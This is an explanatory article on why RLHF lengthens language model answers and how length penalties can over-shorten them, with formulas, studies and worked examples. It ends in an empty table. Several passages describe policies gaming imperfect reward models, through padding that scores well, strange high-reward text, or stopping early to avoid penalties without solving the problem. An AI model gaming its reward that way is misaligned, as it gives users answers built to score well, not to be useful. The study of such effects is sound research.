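# Length penalties in RLHF and overly short responses

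## Why RLHF makes answers longer and where a length penalty enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Language models tend to write longer answers after this training, and the extra length does not always add content.

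A common remedy for overly long answers is a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score as the response gets longer. But a penalty can lead to over-shortening, where training cuts a response below the length its question needs. It can also lead to length collapse, a sustained fall in response length during training, along with a fall in quality or accuracy. How a penalty can cause these failures depends on how the training works and why the answers grew.

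### The training pipeline

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it on example answers to prompts. This second step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and reinforcement learning starts from the resulting SFT model.

The next ingredient is preference data. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a dispreferred answer $y^-$. The labels may come from annotators, from votes on a website, or from another model. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $R(x,y)$. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

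$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, $\Delta$. It is 50% for a gap of 0, about 73% for a gap of 1, and about 95% for a gap of 3. The formula does not specify which feature of the answers should produce the gap. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not show which one is right. A reward model that responds to thoroughness and one that responds to word count may fit the same data about equally well.

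In the last stage the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi$, generates answers and learns from their scores. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model, with $\beta$ setting the penalty's strength. The penalty is included because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgment, and an unconstrained policy can learn to produce strange text that scores well. The KL penalty has no term for length, so it limits growth in length only indirectly, by penalizing any departure from the SFT model.

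Several algorithms can carry out this training:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most early RLHF, compares each answer's score with a learned estimate of the score to expect. The difference is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and PPO limits how far a single update can go.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the learned estimate. It samples several answers to one prompt and, as *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on small reasoning models, describes it, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average while clipping large updates. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.
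- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model.

In mathematics or programming, a computer can often test whether the final answer is correct, and the result can serve as the reward in place of human preferences. This is called a checked-answer or verifiable reward. Unlike a learned reward model, which can give a higher score for extra words that don't make the answer any more correct, it has no learned bias toward long answers, so any growth in length must have another cause. According to a theoretical analysis in *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewards for intermediate reasoning steps, GRPO with checked answers increases length only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones.

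### How much longer the answers became

Researchers had noticed for some years that answers grew longer during RLHF, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, were the first to study the effect in detail. They trained policies and reward models from Llama-7B, a small open model, on three datasets of helpfulness preferences. WebGPT contains long-form answers to general questions, labeled by human annotators. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes determining which answer is preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers, one of them after being instructed to be unhelpful.

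| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Labels matched by always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Labels matched by the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

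Answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT and grew by well over half on RLCD. They grew less on Stack partly because generation stopped at 256 tokens, so the average of 257 is in effect the ceiling. Singhal and colleagues remark that the Stack policy tended to write without any limit after PPO.

The training had worked as measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The PPO policies reached win rates of 58%, 58% and 63% against the SFT models. But the judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have had a length bias of their own.

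Training with DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent the growth. PPO produced no growth, however, with a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3. This is perhaps to be expected, since a short refusal is often the most harmless reply, but it is evidence against the older view that PPO inherently lengthens answers. The growth depends on what the preferences and the reward built from them favour.

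### Measuring the gain that length does not explain

A longer average is not proof of padding, because better answers may simply need more words. To separate the two possibilities, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers of the SFT model and of the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. Inside each bucket they subtracted the average reward of the SFT answers from that of the PPO answers. They then averaged these differences, giving each bucket a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

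$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{R}_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar{R}_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Non-length reward gain (NRG) is an estimate of how much the reward would have risen if every answer had kept its length. Suppose SFT answers of about 100 tokens score 0 on average, and the occasional 200-token SFT answer scores 0.8. If PPO only lengthens all answers to 200 tokens, and they also score 0.8, the total gain is 0.8 and the NRG is zero.

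On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement in reward came from writing longer answers, which scored higher. Total reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that remained when length was held fixed, so a PPO answer scored about as well as an SFT answer of the same length. Roughly a quarter of the gain on RLCD was unrelated to length. On Stack the share was about half, possibly because the answers couldn't get much longer, or because technical questions give the reward model other features to score.

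The 2% figure is uncertain because the two models' answers barely overlapped in length on WebGPT and Stack, leaving few buckets with enough answers from both. The same experiment therefore includes a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. In that run, the non-length share on WebGPT was 15.1%, but the total gain was much smaller, at 0.20. Results from both runs indicate that most of the gain on WebGPT came from length. Win rates are consistent with this, since a reward based only on length reproduced most of PPO's advantage over the SFT models.

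### How a mild tilt becomes a strong bias

The second and fourth rows of the table look hard to reconcile. The longer answer wins only 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, barely above chance, yet the reward correlates with length at 0.72.

The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Label agreement measures how well length predicts people's choices. The correlation, which Singhal and colleagues computed across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, measures how much of the variation in the reward model's scores goes along with length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that had learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time in WebGPT would score the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23. That gap is small, but the scores would still follow length very closely because nothing else affects them. Reinforcement learning then increases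 the score, even if the differences are small, until the KL penalty stops it.

To find out why the reward models learned so little besides length, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded, for every training pair, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the dispreferred one. A large positive value means the reward model is confidently right about the pair, and a large negative value means it is confidently wrong. Most pairs stayed near zero, which suggests that the reward models never learned much from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in the pairs the models got confidently right and the shorter one in the pairs they got confidently wrong, so in both groups the longer answer usually scored higher.

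The confident predictions followed length whether or not length gave the right result. A fairly small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer won, probably shaped the reward model more than the many difficult pairs, in which the difference lay in content. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where the non-length gain was also lowest. Using a larger model did not seem to solve the problem, since reward models built on LLaMA-2 13B were only slightly more accurate. The data's bias toward longer answers was not the whole cause either, because a strong correlation with length remained on RLCD even after the pairs were balanced by length.

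Later work found similar amplification in other reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change a single surface feature, for example by adding redundant phrases to a concise answer. The reward models and language-model judges they tested picked the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They also studied list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs. Because these averages combine length with four other features, they are better evidence of amplification in general than of length bias in particular.

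### Length can carry real information

Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score longer answers higher whether or not they are better. A correlation between reward and length is not by itself evidence of bias, because longer answers sometimes are better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as consistency and freedom from toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally increases with length. A judge who gives credit for information will therefore justifiably favour longer answers on average.

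Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, observe that changing the length of a natural answer usually changes its content too, so comparing long and short answers cannot show whether the reward model is responding to length or content. They therefore wrote artificial pairs in which one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

The sample answers in *A Long Way to Go* include both useful length and padding. One prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The SFT model wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and went through the other options one by one. Another prompt asks why adults do not roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy wrote a rambling paragraph about safety concerns, personal preference and medical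 conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. A reward that rises with length favours both of the longer answers, and a length penalty lowers the score of both.

### The length penalty and its namesake in decoding

A length penalty changes the reward after the reward model has produced it and before the reinforcement learning algorithm uses it. The reward model itself stays as it was. Lamparth and colleagues use a simple version, in which $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer:

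$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

With $\lambda = 4$, one of the values tested, a 300-token answer loses 12 points and a 100-token answer loses 4. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the longer answer gets a higher total reward only if the reward model scores it more than 8 points higher. The length penalty is the same whether the extra 200 tokens contain an explanation or repetition.

*A Long Way to Go* adds $(1 - |y|/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is a reference length and $\sigma$ is a running average of the spread of rewards in a batch. Answers shorter than $N$ receive a bonus and longer ones a deduction. The added term expands to a constant $\sigma$ minus a penalty of $\sigma/N$ per token. The constant is the same for every answer in a batch, so it doesn't favour any of them. The term therefore works much like a fixed penalty per token, except that its size adjusts to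 the scale of the rewards.

Under GRPO, a length penalty has an effect only when the answers sampled for a prompt differ in length. If they are all the same length, the penalty lowers every score equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average score. If the lengths differ, answers longer than the average lose in proportion to the excess, and shorter ones gain. The arithmetic is the same when developers subtract the penalty from a different kind of reward, one based on checking the answer.

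Machine translation has an older "length penalty" that generally helps longer outputs, whereas the penalty in RLHF discourages length. The older one is used in beam search, which tracks several candidate outputs from a trained model and returns the one with the best score, usually the log-probability of the whole sequence. Each additional token adds a negative number to that total. As *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) explains, plain beam search therefore favours shorter outputs on average. Length normalisation corrects for this. Its simplest form, described in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), divides the score by the number of words in the output. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) calls a correction of this type a "length penalty". This correction only changes which output is selected, while the RLHF penalty acts during training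 and changes the model's weights.

### Whether current reward models still favour length

The reward models of 2023 were small, and some of their successors were trained on data that developers curated with length bias in mind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the state of the art, on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

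None of the five models did. The older model, built on DeBERTa, was at chance when the correct answer was concise and did much better when it was verbose, so it was responding to length and hardly at all to correctness. Several of the newer models penalized verbosity so heavily that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the effort to remove the old bias toward length, which appears to have gone too far.

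Outside mathematics, the results are more mixed. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.611 for DeBERTa and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest recent models. Those figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers than others. When the same researchers compared many answers to one prompt, which is closer to what happens in training, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models. That is much lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 reported in 2023, which also came from comparing answers to one prompt. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers differ.

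*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, also suggests a mild reward-model bias toward longer answers. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, reward and length correlated at 0.31, and the reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Even a reward model's mild tilt toward longer answers can lengthen a policy's answers once the policy trains on it. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with an unmodified reward model built on Mistral-7B. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words for Qwen3-4B and from 301 to 318 for Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen3-4B, judged quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, while the rating for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. This reward model was susceptible to such biases. On a test of cases where human preference conflicts with features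 such as length and formatting, its choices matched human preference only 20.3% of the time, the lowest of the five reward models that Liu and colleagues examined. The average of the five was 32.8%, also well below chance.

Current reward models therefore differ in the direction of their length bias as well as its size, so a developer who adds a penalty needs to know which way the model is biased. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted their per-token penalty from the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues class as overcorrected based on the mathematics test. On prompts where such a model already gives wordy answers lower scores, a length penalty adds to the bias toward brevity instead of cancelling a bias toward length.

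## How a length penalty changes the best answer to give

With a length penalty, a shorter answer earns the highest total reward. How much shorter depends on the form of the penalty and on how quickly an answer gains value as it gets longer.

### Three basic forms

Let $n$ be the number of tokens in an answer and $\lambda$ the cost of a single token, in units of reward. The simplest penalty is the fixed charge per token that Singhal and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues used in slightly different forms:

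$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda n$$

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) writes the deduction as $\alpha n/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum response length, so an answer at the limit loses $\alpha$. The paper recommends a small $\alpha$ so that the penalty doesn't disturb the reward too much.

A threshold penalty charges only for tokens beyond a chosen length $n_0$:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\, n - n_0)$$

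The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two length penalties. DAPO, a training method for reasoning models, deducts more reward the further a response runs past a length threshold. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a length limit, and lowers that limit from one training round to the next.

A target-length reward is highest at a chosen length $n_{\text{target}}$ and falls on both sides of it:

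$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\, |n - n_{\text{target}}|$$

The LCPO method states a target length in the prompt and trains the model to follow it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes length-based rewards as a soft alternative to cutting responses off. Some developers also adjust the length penalty to the question's difficulty.

### When another token is worth its cost

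Let $c(n)$ be the content reward, meaning the score that an answer of $n$ tokens earns before any penalty. With a fixed cost per token, the total is $c(n) - \lambda n$, and one more token raises it only if

$$c(n+1) - c(n) > \lambda$$

Under a length penalty, the best answer ends when the next token would add less reward than the penalty takes away. This doesn't depend on how much reward the earlier text earned, so even a very good answer can lose its last example or caveat if that part adds less than the penalty for its length.

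*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) models accuracy as a curve that rises with the length of the reasoning up to some point and is roughly flat afterwards. On the flat part, even a small penalty removes tokens without reducing accuracy. But accuracy usually levels off gradually, so the penalty for each extra token starts to exceed the gain while accuracy is still rising.

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the content reward is

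$$c(n) = 1 - e^{-n/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how many tokens the question needs. An answer of $\tau$ tokens earns 63% of the available reward, and one of $2.3\tau$ tokens earns 90%. An easy question has $\tau = 100$ and a hard one has $\tau = 400$. The next token adds about $\frac{1}{\tau}e^{-n/\tau}$, and setting this equal to $\lambda$ gives the best length:

$$n^* = \tau \ln\frac{1}{\lambda\tau} \quad \text{if } \lambda\tau < 1, \qquad n^* = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

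The best length is zero when $\lambda\tau$ reaches 1, because the first token adds only about $1/\tau$, which is no more than its penalty $\lambda$, and each later token adds less.

| | $\lambda = 0.001$ | $\lambda = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question: best length in tokens | 230 | 69 |
| Easy question: content reward | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Hard question: best length in tokens | 367 | 0 |
| Hard question: content reward | 0.60 | 0 |

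Once the length penalty $\lambda$ reaches 0.0025, the best response to the hard question is no answer, while the best answer to the easy question is shortened but still 139 tokens long.

The penalty starts removing useful content well before that point. At the best length the content reward equals $1 - \lambda\tau$, so the loss grows in proportion to the length the question needs. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the easy answer loses 10% of its content reward and the hard answer loses 40%. The hard answer is still longer, so someone checking only length would not see the problem. It would need 921 tokens to be as complete as the easy one.

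Harder questions do not always get longer answers, either. As questions get harder, the best length, $n^*$, rises to a maximum of $1/(e\lambda)$, which is 368 tokens at $\lambda = 0.001$, and then falls. A question with $\tau = 800$ would get 179 tokens, fewer than the easy question.

A threshold penalty avoids the deletion. With $\lambda = 0.005$ and no penalty on the first 300 tokens, the best answer to each question is 300 tokens long, with content rewards of 0.95 and 0.53. A target of 300 tokens gives the same two lengths, but it also rewards padding. If 20 tokens answer a question completely, the target-length reward still increases when the model adds another 280, whereas the threshold penalty gives no reward for adding more.

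### Adding the KL penalty

These calculations leave out the KL penalty. When training includes one, the best policy is a spread of probabilities over many answers instead of a single answer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive this policy for a reward with a fixed cost per token:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda n}{\beta}\right)$$

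Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Starting from the SFT model's probabilities, training raises the probability of high-reward answers, and the length penalty multiplies the probability of an $n$-token answer by $e^{-\lambda n/\beta}$, so the KL coefficient $\beta$ matters as much as $\lambda$. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$ when they reproduced an early OpenAI summarization project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. With that value and $\lambda = 0.001$, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by about 0.98, and 100 extra tokens multiply it by about 0.14.

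A second illustration shows what this does to average length. Suppose the SFT model has a 0.5% chance of ending its answer at every token. Its lengths then follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 200. Suppose also that the content reward is the same for all answers, so that only the length penalty matters. The new lengths are again geometric, but the chance of ending at each token rises to about 2.5%, and the mean falls to about 40. A handy approximation is

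$$\frac{1}{\text{new mean}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{old mean}} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The second term is 0.02, four times the first, so the penalty largely determines the result. An SFT model with a mean of 400 tokens would end up at about 45, and no starting length would give a mean much above 50.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same penalty would reduce the mean only from 200 to 143. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the policy learn more from the reward model therefore also strengthens the length penalty, even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

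### Where real training departs from the formulas

The fall from 200 to 40 tokens would often be much smaller in practice, because the calculation ignores content. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty for an extra 100 tokens is 0.1. If the added content raises the reward model's score by more than 0.1, the longer answer becomes more likely.

Experiments by Park and colleagues show how large this difference can be. They added the fixed penalty to DPO, at 0.01 per token, and trained on a dataset of conversations with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5. Even at the highest $\beta$, the penalty divided by $\beta$ was 0.02, the same as in the illustration. Yet the answers were slightly longer on average than the SFT model's. The preferred answers in the data were a little longer than the dispreferred ones, and DPO without the penalty lengthened answers considerably, so the penalty had to counteract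 a strong tendency toward longer answers. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs and may not reach the ideal policy.

Reward scales also differ. A reward for checked answers often runs from 0 to 1, so a penalty that adds up to 0.4 is large. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model scored the SFT model's summary of a post at −3.4 and the PPO policy's summary at 2.9. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a penalty of 0.001 per token could lower the total by only about 0.05. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one project may therefore have no effect in another, or far too strong an effect.

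Finally, the formulas describe the best possible policy, while real training makes a limited number of updates from sampled answers. The policy may not learn to tell easy questions from hard ones, and so may shorten its answers to both. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used checked answers and a very simple penalty, cutting responses off at a limit. They attribute the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimization rather than the form of the penalty. They report that changing how they normalized rewards, limited updates and selected samples let them cut length by over 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. If they are right, better optimization can avoid some of the harm blamed on penalties, but not when the most highly rewarded answer is itself too short.

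### Why stopping early is easy to learn

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty per token can create strong local optima, which are policies that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would score higher. Their example is a model that ends its response early to reduce the total penalty, without solving the problem.

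Suppose a problem needs 400 tokens of reasoning, and a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. With a per-token penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$, a full solution earns $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, an empty response earns 0, 100 tokens of unfinished reasoning earn −0.1, and 200 tokens earn −0.2. Adding reasoning to an empty response therefore lowers the reward until the solution is complete.

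If only 20% of a model's full attempts are correct, the average reward for an attempt is $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$, so stopping at once is better. With enough training, the success rate might reach 90%, which would raise the average reward to 0.5. But a policy that has already learned to stop at once rarely produces the long attempts it would need to learn from.

The length penalty also gives a cleaner training signal than the reward for correctness. Any two answers of different length receive penalties that differ by an exact amount, whereas a checker may return 0 for every attempt at a hard problem. A small change to the policy can make answers much shorter. In the geometric example, raising the chance of ending at each token by two percentage points cut the average answer to a fifth of its length.

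Fatemi and colleagues add that the penalty must be large enough to influence the policy, but small enough that its total does not outweigh the reward for a correct answer. They consider it impractical to look for one value that suits every problem, because problems need responses of different lengths. They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment, but the easy and hard questions above show the same conflict.

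### A cost per token compared with discounting

Discounting is another way to favour short answers. It multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each token before it, so a correct answer after $n$ tokens earns about $\gamma^n$. According to Fatemi and colleagues, discounting does not create the misleading local optima that a cost per token does. If the reward is 0 or 1, discounting shrinks it toward zero but never makes it negative. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth $0.2 \times 0.67 = 0.13$, still better than an empty response.

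Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless describe a small cost per token as equivalent to discounting when the reward is a pass-or-fail check at the end. They show that for $\gamma$ close to 1 the average discounted reward is approximately

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $L$ is the average length of the correct answers. With a fixed cost, the average is $p - \lambda\bar{n}$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of all answers, including the wrong ones. If $1-\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are small enough, $p$ decides which policy is best, and length only separates policies that are equally accurate. At larger values the two methods come apart, because a fixed cost also charges for failed attempts and can make trying worth less than nothing. The warning about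 local optima applies to costs of that size.

Heavy discounting can favour a shorter answer that is less likely to be correct. Take a 100-token answer with a 70% chance of being right and a 400-token answer with a 90% chance. At $\gamma = 0.999$ they are worth 0.63 and 0.60, so the shorter answer scores higher. At $\gamma = 0.9995$ they are worth 0.67 and 0.74, and the order reverses. Ayoub and colleagues prove, for a finite set of possible policies, that any finite collection of problems has a value of $\gamma$ close enough to 1 to put accuracy first on every problem. This is compatible with the doubts about finding a single penalty value, because the most sensitive problem in the collection determines how close to 1 $\gamma$ must be, and a value that close may have little effect on length in actual training.

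Their experiments used GRPO with checked answers to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 218 to 170 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH set, the same model's answers shortened from 491 to 385 tokens, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.6%. However, for each model and dataset they reported the setting with the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, so the results show that such a setting existed in each case. In separate runs on Qwen3-1.7B, stronger discounting reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy.

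Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning, not the final answer or its formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker required or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also warn that a policy that changes too fast can collapse, stopping early and losing its ability to reason. To slow the change, they penalized KL divergence from a recent copy of the policy, which they updated during training.

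Fatemi and colleagues have a different concern, that discounting makes distant rewards negligible. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens is worth about 0.00004. If a problem needs more reasoning than that, the policy gets almost no credit for solving it. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports behaviour that fits this account. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, lowering the discount factor on the correctness reward made the model switch between approaches more often and quickly abandon those that did not seem to lead directly to an answer. Performance fell when the factor was too low.

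For these reasons, Fatemi and colleagues recommend neither method and prefer to adjust a PPO setting that controls how far credit for the final reward reaches back to earlier tokens. By their analysis, setting it below 1 favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative.

### Length pressure from other parts of the training

Training can favour short answers even when nobody has added a length penalty. The KL penalty is one possible cause. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies token by token. The charge for token $t$ is approximately

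$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the policy differs from the SFT model by the same amount at every token, a 400-token answer pays four times as much as a 100-token answer. The sums can be considerable. Two runs by Huang and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter model reached total KL values of around 50 and 85. At $\beta = 0.05$, a KL of 50 takes 2.5 points off the reward, or nearly 0.05 per token for a summary of 53 tokens.

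The KL penalty differs from a length penalty because it is zero wherever the policy matches the SFT model. If all answers received the same reward, the ideal policy would be the SFT model, with its lengths unchanged, but actual training may not end there. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four problems that it could not solve. Every answer received zero reward, so the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty drove the updates. The model quickly converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that short responses probably have a lower KL penalty. This explanation is a conjecture from a very small experiment, and their plot shows the minimum response length, so the average may have been higher.

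A larger KL does not always come with longer answers. In their DPO experiments, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL and length, and some models trained with a length penalty moved much further from the SFT model than others whose answers had the same average length. Developers can also keep the KL term from penalizing length by dividing the total KL by the number of tokens, as *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) does when training a small model to stay close to a larger teacher model.

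Discounting is a less common cause of short answers, since Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma = 1$, which turns it off. With a learned reward model, a value below 1 could even lengthen answers, because scores can be negative and discounting moves a negative score toward zero. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a score of −3 counts as −2.7 after 100 tokens and −2.0 after 400, so a poor answer would be penalized less if it were longer.

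Rescaling the rewards can also affect length. Huang and colleagues compared PPO runs with and without reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and the GPT judge preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions performed about equally well, which suggests whitening mainly affected length.

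Many training setups also penalise answers that never end by a fixed amount. Huang and colleagues let the policy generate 53 tokens and cut the summary at the first end-of-text marker. A summary with no marker scores −1 instead of getting the reward model's score. They need this rule partly because they trained the reward model to give a meaningful score only at the marker. The rule also favours brevity, since a summary that runs past the limit scores −1 however good its content is.

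The strength of this pressure depends on how finished answers score. The SFT summary that scored −3.4 would have scored higher by never ending, so the deduction discourages running on only when a finished summary is likely to score above −1. The ranking is usually clearer when answers are checked for correctness. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives −1 to responses that exceed the maximum length, and ranks them below wrong answers. The paper adopted the rule after about 10% of the model's responses repeated themselves excessively and became abnormally long. Under this rule, a model that is close to the limit and has not solved the problem gets a higher reward by stopping with a wrong answer than by continuing past the limit.

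## What happened when penalties were added to learned rewards

Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the same PPO training that had more than doubled answer length on WebGPT. The penalty term was $(1 - |y|/N)\,\sigma$, where $N$ is a reference length and $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation of the rewards. They set $N$ to 50 tokens for RLCD, 100 for WebGPT and 200 for Stack, each close to the SFT model's average.

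On RLCD, answers averaged 94 tokens with standard PPO and 72 tokens with the penalty. With $N = 50$, the penalty subtracts $0.88\sigma$ from the reward for a 94-token answer and $0.44\sigma$ for a 72-token answer, a difference of $0.44\sigma$. The reward model score was 5.50 for standard PPO, 5.20 with the penalty and 4.4 for the SFT model. The shorter answers therefore scored 0.30 points lower than those from standard PPO, but their penalised reward was higher if $\sigma$ is above about 0.68.

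The penalised policy kept nearly three quarters of the gain in score with little more than a third of the growth in length, which suggests that some of the growth was padding. But it won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, a statistically significant deficit. The judges were 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, and they may have been responding partly to length. On RLCD, a policy rewarded only for approaching a target length won 64% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 63% for standard PPO. The 44% could reflect lost content, the judges' preference for longer answers, or both.

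The penalty worked on only one dataset, RLCD. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues also tried several variants, including one that penalized only answers past a length threshold, and these failed in similar ways. Stricter constraints generally made training harder.

"A Long Way to Go" interprets the failures as evidence of how much PPO depends on length. That fits WebGPT, where almost none of the reward gain remained at fixed length, but it fits Stack less well, since about half the gain there was unrelated to length. The penalty per token does not explain the pattern either, since it was smaller on Stack ($0.005\sigma$) and WebGPT ($0.01\sigma$) than on RLCD ($0.02\sigma$). Ordinary instability may have caused some of the trouble, because PPO's convergence was sensitive to the KL coefficient and the batch size.

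### Other ways to limit length in PPO

The same study compared the penalty with three other interventions:

- **A higher KL coefficient.** Singhal and colleagues raised it from 0.04 to 0.12 to keep the policy closer to the SFT model. Larger values impeded convergence.
- **Omitting long outputs.** They replaced any answer more than 24 tokens over $N$ with a randomly chosen answer from the batch. PPO then never made a long answer more probable, but it did not make one less probable either.
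- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted a running mean from the reward and divided by a running standard deviation. Developers use this to steady training, and it contains no term for length.

Each cell below gives the average length in tokens, the win rate against standard PPO, and the reward model's score. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| | RLCD | WebGPT | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
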